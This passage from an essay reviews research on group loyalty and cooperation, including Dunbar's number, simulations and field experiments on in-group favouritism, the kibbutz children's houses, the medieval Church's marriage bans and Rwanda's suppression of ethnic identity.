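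The simulation also measures success by number of children, and few governments judge foreign policy that way. A country that gives more than it gets may be content with the arrangement or may end it. In 2019 Brazil stopped requiring visas from visitors from the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, although all four still required them from Brazilians. A later government decided to restore the requirement. Japan then agreed to let Brazilians in without visas, and its citizens kept their exemption. The other three countries did not, and since April 2025 their citizens have again needed visas. Brazil judged visitors by group, so the requirement also applied to Americans who had played no part in keeping Brazilians out.

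## How many people can cooperate

Nobody can know eight billion people, check whether each of them keeps promises, or agree on rules with them all, so some defenders of group loyalty conclude that cooperation needs a group of limited size and that universal cooperation is impossible however well people mean. But this objection combines four limits with different causes. A person can keep up only so many relationships, tell only so many strangers apart, catch only so many cheats, and learn the customs of only some of humanity. People have found different ways round these limits.

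### Relationships

The best-known estimate of how many relationships a person can keep up is 150. The British anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived it in 1992 from data on other primates. Those that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain. Dunbar reasoned that animals need brainpower to keep track of allies and rivals, so the neocortex limits the size of group that can hold together. He fitted this line to the data:

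log<sub>10</sub> *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log<sub>10</sub> *C*

Here *N* is average group size and *C* is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. In humans *C* is about 4.1, which gives an average group size of 148. Other primates maintain their bonds by grooming, and Dunbar calculated that people in groups this large would have to groom each other for about 42 percent of the day. He suggested that language evolved as a quicker way to bond.

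The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the human ratio were 10 percent lower, the same line would give a group of 103. Humans also have a higher ratio than any other primate, so Dunbar had to extend the line well beyond his data, as he acknowledged. He gave a 95 percent interval of 100 to 231.

Related species also resemble each other partly because they share ancestors, so they don't count as separate pieces of evidence. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) allowed for this in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, using larger data sets and two statistical methods. One method gave an average human group size of 69 to 109 people, depending on the measure of brain size, and the other gave 16 to 42. The version they thought closest to Dunbar's hypothesis gave 69, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 292. They also noted that Dunbar's figure is an average, although people treat it as a maximum.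 In seven of their eight main versions, the top of the interval was above 150.

The link between brain size and group size is in doubt. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* reports that primates in larger groups tended to have slightly smaller brains. Lindenfors and colleagues hoped to end the use of Dunbar's number but were not very confident that they would. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, a 2025 review, still gives about 150 as the natural size of human groups.

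Defenders of the number can cite estimates of people's actual networks. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists estimates from Christmas card lists, wedding invitations, phone records and other sources, which average 154 but range from 78 to 250. These estimates count different kinds of contact, such as families who get a Christmas card and a scientist's co-authors. Studies of how many people Americans know have found much larger numbers. McCarty and colleagues put the average at 291 in 2001, and McCormick, Salganik and Zheng put it at 611 in 2010.

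Dunbar and his colleagues can fit larger numbers into their theory because they think human groups come in layers. *The fractal structure of communities of practice* gives the layer sizes as 5, 15, 50, 150, 500 and 1,500. Each is about three times the one before, so any group of between 5 and 1,500 people is within a factor of two of some layer. A single group near one of these sizes is therefore weak evidence for the theory. Groups clustering at these sizes would be stronger evidence, and Dunbar and Richard Sosis reported such a pattern among utopian communities.

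There is plainly some limit to how many relationships a person can maintain, whatever the data on primates show. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* lists time, memory, motivation and cognitive ability among its causes, and time alone is enough to impose a limit. Someone who spends three hours a day on other people has about seven hours a year for each of 150 people, 44 minutes for each of 1,500, and half a millisecond for everyone alive.

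But this is a limit on friendship, and most cooperation doesn't need friendship. Maclean's, in *How socializing led proto humans to develop language and culture*, describes Dunbar's 150 as the number of people who can maintain stable relations without police or representative institutions. On that reading, larger groups can still cooperate if they have institutions. The limit is also no argument for nations in particular, because the citizens of a country of 60 million are strangers to nearly all their compatriots as well as to nearly all foreigners.

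### Telling strangers apart

People can deal with strangers without liking them, but they have to know which one cheated. This is harder with outsiders because of out-group homogeneity bias, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (Montrey and Shultz, 2019) describes a simulation in which this bias alone produces favouritism.

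The simulation has 1,000 agents in two groups, which they belong to purely by chance. Each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with ten neighbours, and receiving help is worth three times what giving it costs. From experience, an agent estimates two probabilities for each neighbour: *p*, the chance that the neighbour cooperates when the agent does, and *q*, the chance that the neighbour cooperates when the agent defects. It cooperates if

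*pb* − *c* > *qb*, which means *p* − *q* > *c* / *b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *p* has to exceed *q* by more than 1/3 for an agent to cooperate. Both estimates start at 1/2, so everyone begins by defecting. Each time a neighbour answers defection with defection, *q* falls. After five such rounds *q* is 1/7, and the agent tries cooperating. If the neighbour has reached the same point, both do well, *p* rises, and they keep cooperating. Cooperation settled at about 84 percent, and agents treated insiders and outsiders alike.

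Montrey and Shultz then made the agents unable to tell outsiders apart, so that each kept a single *p* and a single *q* for the whole of the other group. At first the agents cooperated more with outsiders than with insiders, because they pooled their experience of outsiders and learned faster that defecting left them worse off. But agents occasionally defect by mistake, and newcomers, who replace 1 percent of the population each round, start by defecting. When an insider defects, an agent blames only that insider. When an outsider defects, the agent thinks worse of every outsider and may defect against all of its outside neighbours, who then think worse of the agent's whole group. Cooperation between the groups broke down, but it survived within them.

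No agent in this model dislikes outsiders or prefers insiders. The feud resembles the one that starts when people choose to judge a whole group by its most recent cheat, except that these agents cannot judge any other way.

Agents showed less favouritism, cooperating more with outsiders, when cooperation brought larger benefits and when there were more groups. With 20 groups, an agent's ten neighbours mostly come from different groups, so judging by group is almost the same as judging individuals. Having fewer neighbours also reduced favouritism when there were many groups, but it made little difference with only two groups, even when each agent had just three neighbours.

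The model fits Tajfel's experiments poorly, although Montrey and Shultz suggest that it helps to explain favouritism between arbitrary groups like his. Tajfel's boys favoured their own group from the start, without any experience of the others, while the simulated agents began by treating outsiders better. The model is more convincing for groups that deal with each other for a long time, but even there it exaggerates how hard it is to tell outsiders apart. Real people find this harder than telling members of their own group apart, but they can usually do it, especially with help. For example, a pedestrian who reads the number plate of the van that hit her can blame one driver and has no need to distrust van drivers in general.

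### Catching cheats

People who identify a cheat must also be able to do something about it. Ethnically mixed places often have worse drains, schools and rubbish collection than places with a single ethnic group, and one common explanation is that people care less about neighbours from other groups. *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues, 2007) tested this explanation against several others with 300 randomly chosen residents of a poor, ethnically mixed part of Kampala, Uganda, where services such as rubbish collection depended almost entirely on voluntary contributions.

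To measure affection, the researchers gave each player 1,000 shillings, about a day's income, to divide with two people whose photographs the player could see. The recipients couldn't see who the player was. On average, players kept 540 shillings and gave 230 to each recipient, and they gave no more to members of their own ethnic group. In another version, players had two 500-shilling coins and could not give both to the same person, so anyone who kept one had to choose between the recipients. Players still showed no clear preference for their own group. A survey also found that ethnic groups hardly differed in which public services they wanted.

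To test whether people from the same group work together better, the researchers put a low screen between two players, gave each two pieces of a four-piece jigsaw, and had them solve it by talking. Pairs from the same ethnic group succeeded 48 percent of the time and mixed pairs 38 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In another game, one player talked another through opening a combination lock, and shared ethnicity made no difference.

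Shared ethnicity did seem to make people easier to find. The researchers gave 148 residents the name, photograph and parish of a stranger, and promised up to 20,000 shillings, more than half a month's average income, to anyone who tracked the stranger down within a day. Residents found 43 percent of the strangers from their own ethnic group and 28 percent of the others. Only 51 residents were looking for someone from their own group, so the true gap could be much smaller. If it is real, people who cheat members of their own group have more reason to expect to be tracked down.

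Players also behaved differently when recipients could see who was giving. The roughly 40 percent who had always kept a coin for themselves in the game with two coins now gave members of their own group between 23 and 52 shillings more than they gave others, depending on how the researchers defined shared ethnicity. All the players took part in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each could keep 1,000 shillings or put them into a joint project that increased the money by half and split it equally between the two players. A contributor therefore lost 250 shillings and gave the partner 750. Fifty-six percent contributed, and players were about 18 percentage points more likely to contribute when their partner was from the same ethnic group.

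In the last version, a third player watched and could pay 500 shillings to wipe out either player's earnings. Contributions rose to 62 percent, and the preference for members of the same group disappeared. The third players punished about a third of those who kept their money and a sixth of those who contributed. Before punishment, a player whose partner contributes 62 percent of the time earns an average of 1,215 shillings by contributing and 1,465 by keeping the money. Punishment reduces these averages to roughly 1,010 and 980, so the threat was just large enough to make contributing more profitable.

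Habyarimana and colleagues concluded that people cooperated with members of their own group because they expected them to return cooperation and punish cheats, not because they liked them more. *Ethnic Identity, Collective Action and Conflict*, a summary from the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, which helped to fund the research, suggests that such expectations may be easier to change than deep dislike. That is plausible, but the experiments covered one part of one city, and in the experiment of Romano and colleagues people favoured compatriots even in private. The enforcers in the Habyarimana experiments weren't neutral either, since those who had been generous in the earlier game punished 58 percent of cheats when all three players came from the same group and 35 percent when they didn't.

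### Sharing conventions

Two honest people can still fail to cooperate if they follow different rules. A seller who expects to haggle names a high price, and a buyer who takes the first price as final walks away. In 2003, Richard McElreath, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a mathematical model in which group markers, such as dress and dialect, help people avoid these failures.

In the model, everyone follows one of two rules, and nobody can see in advance which rule another person follows. Two people who meet each earn 1 + δ if they follow the same rule and 1 if they don't. Everyone also has one of two visible markers (say, a red hat or a blue one) and tends to deal with people who have the same marker. People copy those who do well, and some people move between groups.

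Suppose people follow either rule A or rule B and wear either red or blue hats. In one village, 90 percent follow rule A and 90 percent wear red. In the next, 10 percent follow rule A and 10 percent wear red. Within each village, the colour of a person's hat gives no clue to their rule. If the two villages mix completely, 82 percent of people will either follow rule A and wear red or follow rule B and wear blue. People who choose partners at random will then share a rule with half of them, while those who choose partners with the same hat will share a rule with about 70 percent. People in red hats who follow rule A do better than people in red hats who follow rule B, so others copy them, and hats become an even better guide to people's rules.

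In the simulations, markers became tied to rules if groups kept different rules, if people could choose partners fairly accurately by marker, and if they usually learned a rule and a marker from the same person. The link was strongest at the borders between groups, where people most often met others who followed a different rule.

The idea that group markers show which conventions people follow explains them better than the idea that they identify generous people. If everyone in a red hat helped everyone else in a red hat, a selfish person could put one on and collect the benefits. Hammond and Axelrod's simulated agents avoided this problem because children inherited colour and strategy together. Nobody gains by pretending to follow a convention, because the impostor also suffers when people fail to coordinate. McElreath and colleagues added that punishment can turn cooperation into a matter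 of convention. If villagers fine anyone who grazes too many sheep, a newcomer does best to keep a small flock, and so benefits from knowing the local rule.

The argument is theoretical, and McElreath and colleagues had little data to test it with. They mentioned one study from around Lake Baringo in Kenya that seemed to fit their prediction about borders, but judged the data inadequate. People in the model can also follow only one rule, but real people can learn several. BaYaka foragers and Ngandu farmers in the Central African Republic live in the same villages and regularly exchange food, although their beliefs differ. Airline pilots and air traffic controllers from different countries speak English to each other and their own languages at home. To cooperate, people need to share only the rules for the task at hand, not a whole culture.

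### Law, money and reputation

Law, money and reputation systems let people cooperate without some of the knowledge that small groups rely on. A court does for strangers roughly what the third player did in Kampala. Two people in a dispute don't need to know each other or have friends who will take revenge, because judges and police specialise in catching cheats.

Organisations also save people from having to consult everyone. The number of pairs in a group of *N* people is *N*(*N* − 1)/2, which comes to 11,175 for a group of 150. If the group divides into 15 teams of ten and only the team leaders consult across teams, the number of pairs falls to 780. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* models the output of a group without such layers as

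μ*N*<sup>β</sup> − λ*N*<sup>2</sup>,

where μ measures how productive people are, β how output grows with numbers, and λ what it costs to coordinate each pair. Output is highest when *N* = (μβ / 2λ)<sup>1/(2 − β)</sup>. If β is 1, so that each extra person adds the same amount, halving the cost of coordination doubles the best size. On this account the limit depends on costs that better communication can reduce.

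Money lets people cooperate without remembering who owes whom a favour. Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni (2013) ran an experiment in which people could repeatedly help anonymous partners, and found that they helped less in larger groups. The researchers then handed out tokens that were worth nothing in themselves. Participants began to give a token in return for help and to demand one before helping, and cooperation no longer fell as groups grew.

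A reputation system lets customers learn from earlier customers' experiences. Paul Resnick and colleagues sold matched sets of old postcards on eBay, some under the name of an established seller with a good record and some under new names. Buyers paid the established seller about 8 percent more.

Some of these systems replace the group, while others depend on one. According to the economic historian Avner Greif, Jewish merchants from the Maghreb in the eleventh century employed agents across the Mediterranean whom they rarely saw. They told each other about any agent who cheated, and none of them would hire him again. This worked only while news stayed within the group and members kept to the boycott, so they rarely hired outsiders. Genoese merchants relied more on contracts and courts and could employ a wider range of people. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute Greif's account, arguing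 that the Maghreb merchants used courts too. Montrey and Shultz mention another simulation, by Nakamura and Masuda, in which favouritism arose because the simulated agents shared news about reputations only within their own group.

Courts also need the support of a group, though its members need not share an ancestry or a religion. Someone has to pay the judges, and officials have to enforce rulings against their own relatives. Money can work with less support. After the Somali government collapsed in 1991, people went on using Somali shillings, although no working central bank backed them. But the currency still depended on a convention, since people accepted the notes only because they expected others to accept them.

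Richerson and Boyd have described the institutions of large societies as ways of working around a psychology that suits tribes. An army of a million, for example, relies on loyalty within small units and on flags and uniforms that make strangers feel like comrades. In *A Tribalism Vaccine* (2023), an opinion piece for Prosocial World, the anthropologist David Samson argues that symbols first allowed people to trust strangers. He proposes a "Team Human" identity above all the others, whose members would hold it sacred to change their beliefs when the evidence changes. Such a symbol might make people more willing to deal with strangers, but it would not reveal who was wearing it dishonestly. The experiments in Kampala suggest that a reliable enforcer can do more for cooperation than a shared identity, at least between people who have no quarrel.

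Institutions can also shut people out. A stranger without papers may be unable to open a bank account or sign a lease, however honest she is. Where everybody relies on institutions, she can be worse off than she would be in a village, where people could at least get to know her.

### Who looks after whom

If nobody can look after everyone, people have to divide the work. Goodin (1988) saw national duties as a way of sharing out the duties that everyone owes to everyone, and compared states to lifeguards. If hundreds of people dive in to save one drowning swimmer, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard, who then has a special duty to save swimmers, although the swimmers matter no more to the lifeguard than to anyone else.

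Goodin argued for dividing duties in this way because people get better at a job by specialising, nobody can absorb the details of a great many cases at once, and some systems, such as a criminal trial, work only if each person has an advocate. The limit on how many cases a person can absorb is of the same kind as Dunbar's, but here it supports a division of labour, not a preference for insiders.

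His account also explains why international law sometimes requires a country to treat foreigners better than its own citizens, even though people usually assume that citizens should always be treated better. A government may conscript its citizens but generally not foreign residents. It may let a factory's fumes harm its own people but not people across the border, and it may dam a river that flows only through its own territory but not one that a neighbour depends on. These rules would make no sense if national duties were simply a stronger form of concern, but they do if each government manages the benefits and burdens of the people assigned to it and has no authority to impose burdens on people assigned to other governments.

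Goodin contrasted his view with the idea of a nation as a club for mutual benefit. Such a club would have no reason to keep members who could never contribute, such as some people born with severe disabilities, and would have reason to turn away refugees who would cost more than they brought in. On Goodin's view, a state may not abandon the people assigned to it, whether or not they can contribute. He held that all states are jointly responsible for refugees, and that until one takes them in, it is wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly at the refugees' expense.

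Goodin also accepted Miller's point that the present system leaves poor people to poor governments, and concluded that richer states should help or the world should change which states are responsible for whom. Critics replied that a poor country might then have to volunteer to become a rich country's colony. Goodin answered that this would follow only if its people didn't care much about governing themselves and the rich country really looked after them. He concluded that, as things stand, putting compatriots first is often wrong.

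Partialists such as Scheffler and Seglow (2010) argue that special duties come from the relationship itself. If a mother could swap her child for another who needs her just as much, Goodin can say that swapping would upset both children, but not that she owes her own child something she never owed the other. This objection to Goodin is strong for families but weaker for nations, which regularly take in new citizens and let old ones leave.

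A more practical difficulty is that when a duty belongs to all states together, each can easily leave it to the others. The United Nations refugee agency counts about 4.4 million people with no nationality or an uncertain one, and believes the true number is higher. Goodin admitted that no particular state has to take in any particular refugee, which leaves refugees like swimmers on a crowded beach without a lifeguard. His argument implies that states should assign responsibility by agreeing who takes whom. In 2015 European Union governments decided to move up to 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. They moved about 35,000, and Hungary and Poland took none.

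## What attempts to abolish group loyalty have cost

Goodin thought of special duties as a division of labour, which people may redraw when another arrangement works better. Some societies have redrawn it to weaken a particular loyalty. The kibbutzim of Israel moved the daily care of children from parents to the community, the medieval Church stopped clans from marrying among themselves, and Rwanda's government outlawed ethnic "divisionism" after the genocide of 1994. Their leaders wanted people to be loyal to the kibbutz, to Christendom or to Rwanda instead, rather than give up group loyalty altogether. These attempts can therefore show what it takes to replace one loyalty with another, but not what a society without any would be like.

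### Children's houses on the kibbutz

A kibbutz is a settlement whose members traditionally owned everything in common and took equal shares. Jewish settlers founded the first in 1910, and at their height in the 1980s about 270 kibbutzim had nearly 130,000 residents. The founders expected parents with households of their own to put their children's interests before the community's, and they wanted to free women from housework. Most kibbutzim therefore moved babies into a children's house within weeks of birth, where nurses fed, washed and taught them alongside children of the same age. Children spent two or three hours with their parents in the late afternoon, then went back to the children's house to sleep. At night one or two women listened for crying from all the houses, and different women took over every week.

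In 1994 the Israeli psychologist Abraham Sagi and colleagues compared kibbutz infants who slept in a children's house with kibbutz infants who had similar daytime care but slept at home. Each mother left her child briefly in an unfamiliar room and then came back. Psychologists call infants securely attached if they seek comfort from their mother when she returns and then go back to playing. Of the 25 infants who slept at home, 20 were securely attached, compared with 11 of the 23 who slept in a children's house. The samples were small, and the two sets of families may have differed in other ways. But the infants had similar care during the day, so the most likely cause of the difference is that those in the children's house had to rely at night on women they barely knew.

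Communal sleeping was hard on parents too. Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher reported in *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975) that mothers pushed hardest for children to sleep at home. The children's houses had not freed women from traditional women's work, since nearly all the nurses were women. One kibbutz after another voted to bring the children home, and the last gave up communal sleeping in the late 1990s. Couples who had lived in one or two rooms now needed more space, and the building work added to debts that many kibbutzim already struggled to repay. Children still spent their days in communal nurseries, so the kibbutzim gave up only the attempt to replace parents at night.

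### Whether members cooperated with outsiders

Many opponents of group loyalty hope that people who learn to put their community before their family will then treat everyone well. Ruffle and Sosis (2006), in *Cooperation and the in-group-out-group bias*, tested this hope in a field experiment with kibbutz members. Two participants who did not know each other's identity had access to an envelope containing 100 shekels, and each decided privately how much to take. If their requests totalled more than 100, both got nothing. Otherwise the researchers increased whatever was left by half and split it equally between the two participants.

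For each shekel a player leaves in the envelope, the player and the partner each receive 0.75 shekels, so the player loses a quarter of a shekel. If both players leave everything, they end with 75 shekels each, compared with 50 if each takes half.

Ruffle and Sosis found that kibbutz members cooperated more with other kibbutz members than with city residents. When their partner came from a city, they cooperated as much as city residents did. They also found that members cooperated mostly because cooperative people were more likely to join and stay, and that growing used to kibbutz life explained little. If so, a whole country could not get the same result by copying the institutions, because it cannot choose its citizens in this way.

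Other loyalties grew strong on the kibbutz. Shepher studied 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up in kibbutzim and found none between two people who had spent their first six years in the same children's group. He concluded that they felt like brothers and sisters, though later interviews showed that some had been attracted to one another. Loyalty to the nation was strong too. Less than 4 percent of Israelis lived on kibbutzim in 1967, but about 200 of the roughly 800 Israeli soldiers who died in that year's war came from them. Many kibbutzim stood on exposed borders and attracted committed Zionists, so communal upbringing may not have caused this loyalty, but it did not make people indifferent to group loyalty.

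### Breaking up the clans

The Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, worked against family loyalty for much longer and on a much larger scale. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) argues that the Church's marriage rules broke up Europe's clans and so made Europeans more willing to trust strangers. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, a member of the team, expanded the argument in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020).

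They argue that people in most farming societies relied on relatives for land, work and defence. Marriage between cousins renews a tie between two branches of one family instead of linking two unrelated families. A society in which cousins marry in every generation therefore divides into dense, separate networks, where children learn to obey their elders and stand by their relatives.

From about the year 500, the Church set out to prevent marriage between relatives. It first attacked customs that kept families allied, such as a man marrying his brother's widow. It then banned marriage between more and more distant relatives until, early in the second millennium, the ban reached sixth cousins and their in-laws. The Church also acted against polygamy, concubinage, remarriage and the adoption of heirs, which caused many family lines to die out. It encouraged people to choose their own spouses,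 and often required new couples to set up their own households.

Few people could have obeyed the widest version of the ban. If every couple has two children who grow up and have families, and no two branches of a family tree overlap, each person has 4<sup>*k*</sup> cousins of the *k*th degree. That is 4 first cousins, 16 second cousins and 4,096 sixth cousins, with a total of 5,460 people out to sixth cousins. Real branches did overlap, and a medieval villager was probably related in some way to nearly everyone nearby. In 1215 the Church reduced the limit to third cousins, or 84 people on the same assumptions.

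Schulz and colleagues counted how many centuries each country's ancestors had lived under the Church before 1500, allowing for later migration. They measured the strength of kinship by the share of marriages between cousins and by an index based on anthropologists' records, mostly from around 1900, of cousin marriage, polygamy, extended households, clans and marriage within the community. They compared these with 24 measures of psychology and behaviour, including how many parking tickets each country's United Nations diplomats left unpaid in New York while they had immunity.

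Countries with longer exposure to the Church scored higher on a combined scale of individualism and fairness towards strangers, with a correlation of 0.63. People there also reported a smaller gap between their trust in family, neighbours and people they knew and their trust in foreigners, new acquaintances and followers of other religions. A smaller gap can mean less trust in family as well as more trust in strangers. Within Europe, however, Schulz and colleagues used a question about trust in people generally, and found more trust in regions with less cousin marriage.

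Across 92 Italian provinces, with each doubling of the rate of cousin marriage, unpaid donors gave strangers about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 28. Differences between the old kingdoms of northern and southern Italy did not account for this pattern. In the provinces with the most cousin marriage, people kept about 40 percent of their wealth in cash, and fewer than 30 percent used cheques. In provinces with almost none, people kept less than 15 percent in cash, and more than 60 percent used cheques.

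### Objections to the Church theory

The theory holds only if Europeans once had strong clans for the Church to break up. In the Harvard Gazette's *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019), Schulz said there was good evidence that European kinship had once been much like kinship elsewhere. Other researchers dispute this. According to *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits*, genetic and chemical analysis of remains from early farming communities in western Europe shows that women often married outside their community and that cousin marriage was limited. *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce* adds that people in the Roman West had largely avoided marrying close relatives before they became Christian, so the Church reinforced an existing trend.

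If these critics are right, the Church may have spread most easily where clans were already weak. Schulz and colleagues partly answer this by comparing regions within the same country and controlling for the extent to which each had belonged to the Roman Empire. But they accept that nobody can establish the causes beyond doubt without a decisive natural experiment.

Their data on the children of immigrants support one half of the theory better than the other. Among people who grew up in the same European country, those whose mothers came from societies with weaker kinship trusted strangers more. This also held among families from countries that the Church had barely touched, which suggests that kinship matters whether or not the Church changed it. But the theory also predicts much weaker effects from the Eastern Church, which never banned cousin marriage as broadly as the Western Church did.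 Among the children of immigrants, a century under the Eastern Church was associated with at least as large a difference in individualism, conformity and trust as a century under the Western Church, though not in expecting others to be fair.

### Favouring compatriots without clans

Even if the Church did weaken clans, people may have gone on favouring other groups. In their experiment with 42 nations, Romano and colleagues found no sign that favouritism towards compatriots varied with the strength of kinship, past exposure to the Western Church, the rule of law or the effectiveness of government. In Pakistan, where more than half of marriages are between cousins, the bias was *d* = 0.11, compared with 0.17 in the United Kingdom.

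Cooperation in general did vary between nations. People in Japan passed on an average of 34 percent of their money across all partners, and people in Bolivia 49 percent. Romano and colleagues found more cooperation in nations with a longer history under the Western Church, more egalitarian and individualistic values, and more opportunity to form new relationships. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation, but it fits Schulz and colleagues' claim that people are more generous to strangers where clans are weak.

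Greater generosity to strangers is a gain even when favouritism stays the same, because meetings between strangers then go better on average. But the unchanged favouritism is evidence against the hope that breaking up families will make people impartial between nations.

The experiment is a limited test of this hope. Favouritism hardly varied between nations, so kinship had little variation to explain. The participants were also online survey takers, who probably included few members of close-knit rural clans.

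### What the clan had provided

The changes that made people more trusting of strangers also weakened the support they got from relatives. In *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a Harvard account of the research, Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers, denied that weaker kinship is better and pointed out that tight families provide a financial safety net. In Italy, people in provinces with more cousin marriage borrowed more from family and friends and less from banks. Schulz and colleagues treat this as a sign of low trust in strangers, but it also means that people whom banks turn away may still be able to borrow from a relative.

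In medieval Europe, the loss of clan support fell hardest on people such as orphans, childless widows and the old. A childless couple who could not adopt an heir had nobody to inherit their land or care for them. The British anthropologist Jack Goody argued in 1983 that the Church gained, because people without heirs often left it their property. Parishes, monasteries and, much later, public poor relief took over some of the support clans had given, but not everywhere or immediately.

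The Church also relied on force and asked kings and other secular rulers to police marriages. The rules could separate couples who wanted to stay together. In 998 a council in Rome ordered King Robert II of France to leave his wife Bertha, his second cousin, and he eventually gave her up.

Europeans who could no longer rely on clans formed other groups. Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini have contrasted China, where clans organised much cooperation, with Europe, where unrelated people joined guilds, religious orders and self-governing towns. These groups also had outsiders. Many guilds kept out Jews, and most restricted what women could do. Loyalty to Christendom could also be deadly. In 1096, bands of crusaders on their way to the First Crusade massacred Jews in the towns of the Rhineland. There is no evidence that the end of clans caused these killings, but the Church's preaching against cousin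 marriage did not teach people to treat unbelievers fairly.

### Outlawing ethnicity in Rwanda

In about a hundred days in 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed as many as a million people, including more than 70 percent of the Tutsi minority. In the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials had introduced identity cards that recorded each person's ethnicity, and militias at roadblocks used them during the genocide to pick out Tutsi. After a Tutsi-led rebel army won the war, the new government left ethnicity off the cards.

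*Erasing Ethnicity?* (Blouin and Mukand, 2019) describes how Rwanda's government dropped ethnic terms from the census and public discussion, and rewrote textbooks to present the division between Hutu and Tutsi as a Belgian invention. The government also sent people to re-education camps and required everyone to join a monthly community work project. In effect, it tried to build a common Rwandan identity while punishing people who spoke of the old ones.

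Rwanda punished people under laws against "divisionism" and "genocide ideology". The 2008 genocide ideology law covered attempts to incite mass killing, but also "laughing at one's misfortune" and "stirring up ill feelings", with sentences of 10 to 25 years in prison. Rwanda replaced it with a narrower law in 2013. People reported by village informants could also lose access to government services or the local farming cooperative.

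### What the radio changed

The laws applied everywhere in Rwanda, so researchers cannot compare villages with and without them. Blouin and Mukand instead studied the state station, Radio Rwanda, which promotes the new national identity. Hills block its signal in some places, so villages in the same district often differ in whether they receive it. In 2013 and 2014 they ran experiments with 438 farmers from 52 villages. They could not ask about ethnicity, so they asked whether each farmer qualified for a state fund for genocide survivors, which accepts only Tutsi.

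In a memory test, participants saw photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and heard a neutral remark about each, such as that he liked long walks. Later they had to match the remarks to the faces. With random guessing, about 42 percent of mistakes would confuse two men of the same ethnic group. The figure was 86 percent in villages without the signal and 10 to 13 percentage points lower in villages with it. Ethnicity therefore mattered less to people in villages with the signal, but they still sorted faces by ethnicity far more often than chance would predict. Some of this may only mean that similar faces are easy to confuse, because the researchers chose men who looked typical of their groups.

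Participants who could receive the station were also about 16 percentage points more likely to choose partners from the other ethnic group for a joint task. In a trust game like the one in the oxytocin experiment, each sender had 600 francs, about a day's wage, and the researchers doubled whatever the sender passed to a stranger. When the choices were private, senders in villages with the signal passed about as much to their own group as senders elsewhere did, but 47 percent more to the other ethnic group. Greater trust in outsiders therefore closed the gap between groups.

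Critics of Rwanda's reconciliation policy, such as the political scientist Susan Thomson, say that people only pretend to get along because they fear the authorities. To test this, Blouin and Mukand told some participants in the trust game that the researchers would write their choices on a public board. In villages without the radio signal, people offered over 25 percent more in public than in private, as the critics would expect. In villages with it, people offered about the same in both cases. The radio may therefore have changed how people felt and not just how they behaved in public. Radio listeners may instead have doubted that a private choice would stay private, but the memory test is less open to this objection because its participants had no reason to think it was about ethnicity.

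These results are less certain than the percentages make them look. Only 92 people played the private game with a partner from the other ethnic group. The raw offers were lower in villages with the signal, and became higher only when Blouin and Mukand adjusted for differences such as district and distance from towns and radio towers. They also warned that the improvement might not last if the government's priorities changed, and that propaganda may work better in a country without a free press.

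### Who pays for the silence

Critics of the government have suffered most. Prosecutors used the divisionism law against newspapers such as *Umuseso* and *Umuco*. In 2010 the opposition politician Victoire Ingabire visited the national genocide memorial and said that Rwanda should also remember the Hutu who had died. Courts later convicted her of conspiracy and of minimising the genocide, and she spent about eight years in prison. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression.

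A ban on ethnic language also makes some complaints hard to voice. Tutsi lead the government, but it is hard to show whether it favours them if nobody may count how many senior posts each group holds. Blouin and Mukand note that economists have predicted that autocratic governments like this one, which represent a minority, will push hardest to build a single nation.

Suppressing group identities also harms poor minorities. Hintjens (2008) argued in *Post-genocide identity politics in Rwanda* that people have a right to define their own identity without coercion, and that governments should not treat the identity politics of the poor as if it were the mobilisation that led to genocide. In 2007, under government pressure, the main organisation of the Twa, a small and very poor minority, changed its name from one that described them as indigenous Rwandans to one that described them as potters.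 Without a name that identifies the Twa as a group, it is harder to ask for help with their problems.

Ethnicity has also returned through commemoration of the genocide. Baldwin's *Constructing identity through commemoration* describes a yearly mourning period when officials and broadcasters speak openly of ethnic identity, which the state refuses to recognise for the rest of the year. Baldwin calls the result "survivor nationalism". The survivors' fund makes the same ethnic distinction by excluding the families of Hutu who died. In everyday speech, according to Blouin and Mukand, "survivor" means Tutsi and *génocidaire*, French for someone who took part in the killing, means Hutu. These terms preserve the ethnic division and associate Hutu with guilt.

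Kibbutz parents who disliked the children's houses could argue against them in a meeting, win a vote and take their children home. But a Rwandan who thinks the ban on ethnic politics has gone too far cannot safely say so, which means the government cannot learn how many people agree.

Burundi, Rwanda's southern neighbour, has the same ethnic groups and a history of massacres, but it chose to recognise the groups and divide power between them. Its 2005 constitution gave Hutu 60 percent and Tutsi 40 percent of the seats in the National Assembly, and allowed neither group more than half of the army. Burundi is poorer than Rwanda, and its government has also jailed and killed opponents. But the violence there in 2015 followed party lines more than ethnic ones, and neither country has returned to mass ethnic killing. Rwanda's peace is therefore weak evidence that banning the old loyalties was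 necessary.

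## What attempts to widen the group have achieved and cost

Burundi kept the labels Hutu and Tutsi but made the two groups share one parliament and one army. Most attempts to widen the group similarly let people keep their religion, caste or tribe, and add a team or nation that includes both sides. Researchers have tested this on groups as small as 22 boys at a summer camp, and on people in six countries who could pay into a fund for the whole world.

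### Boys at a summer camp

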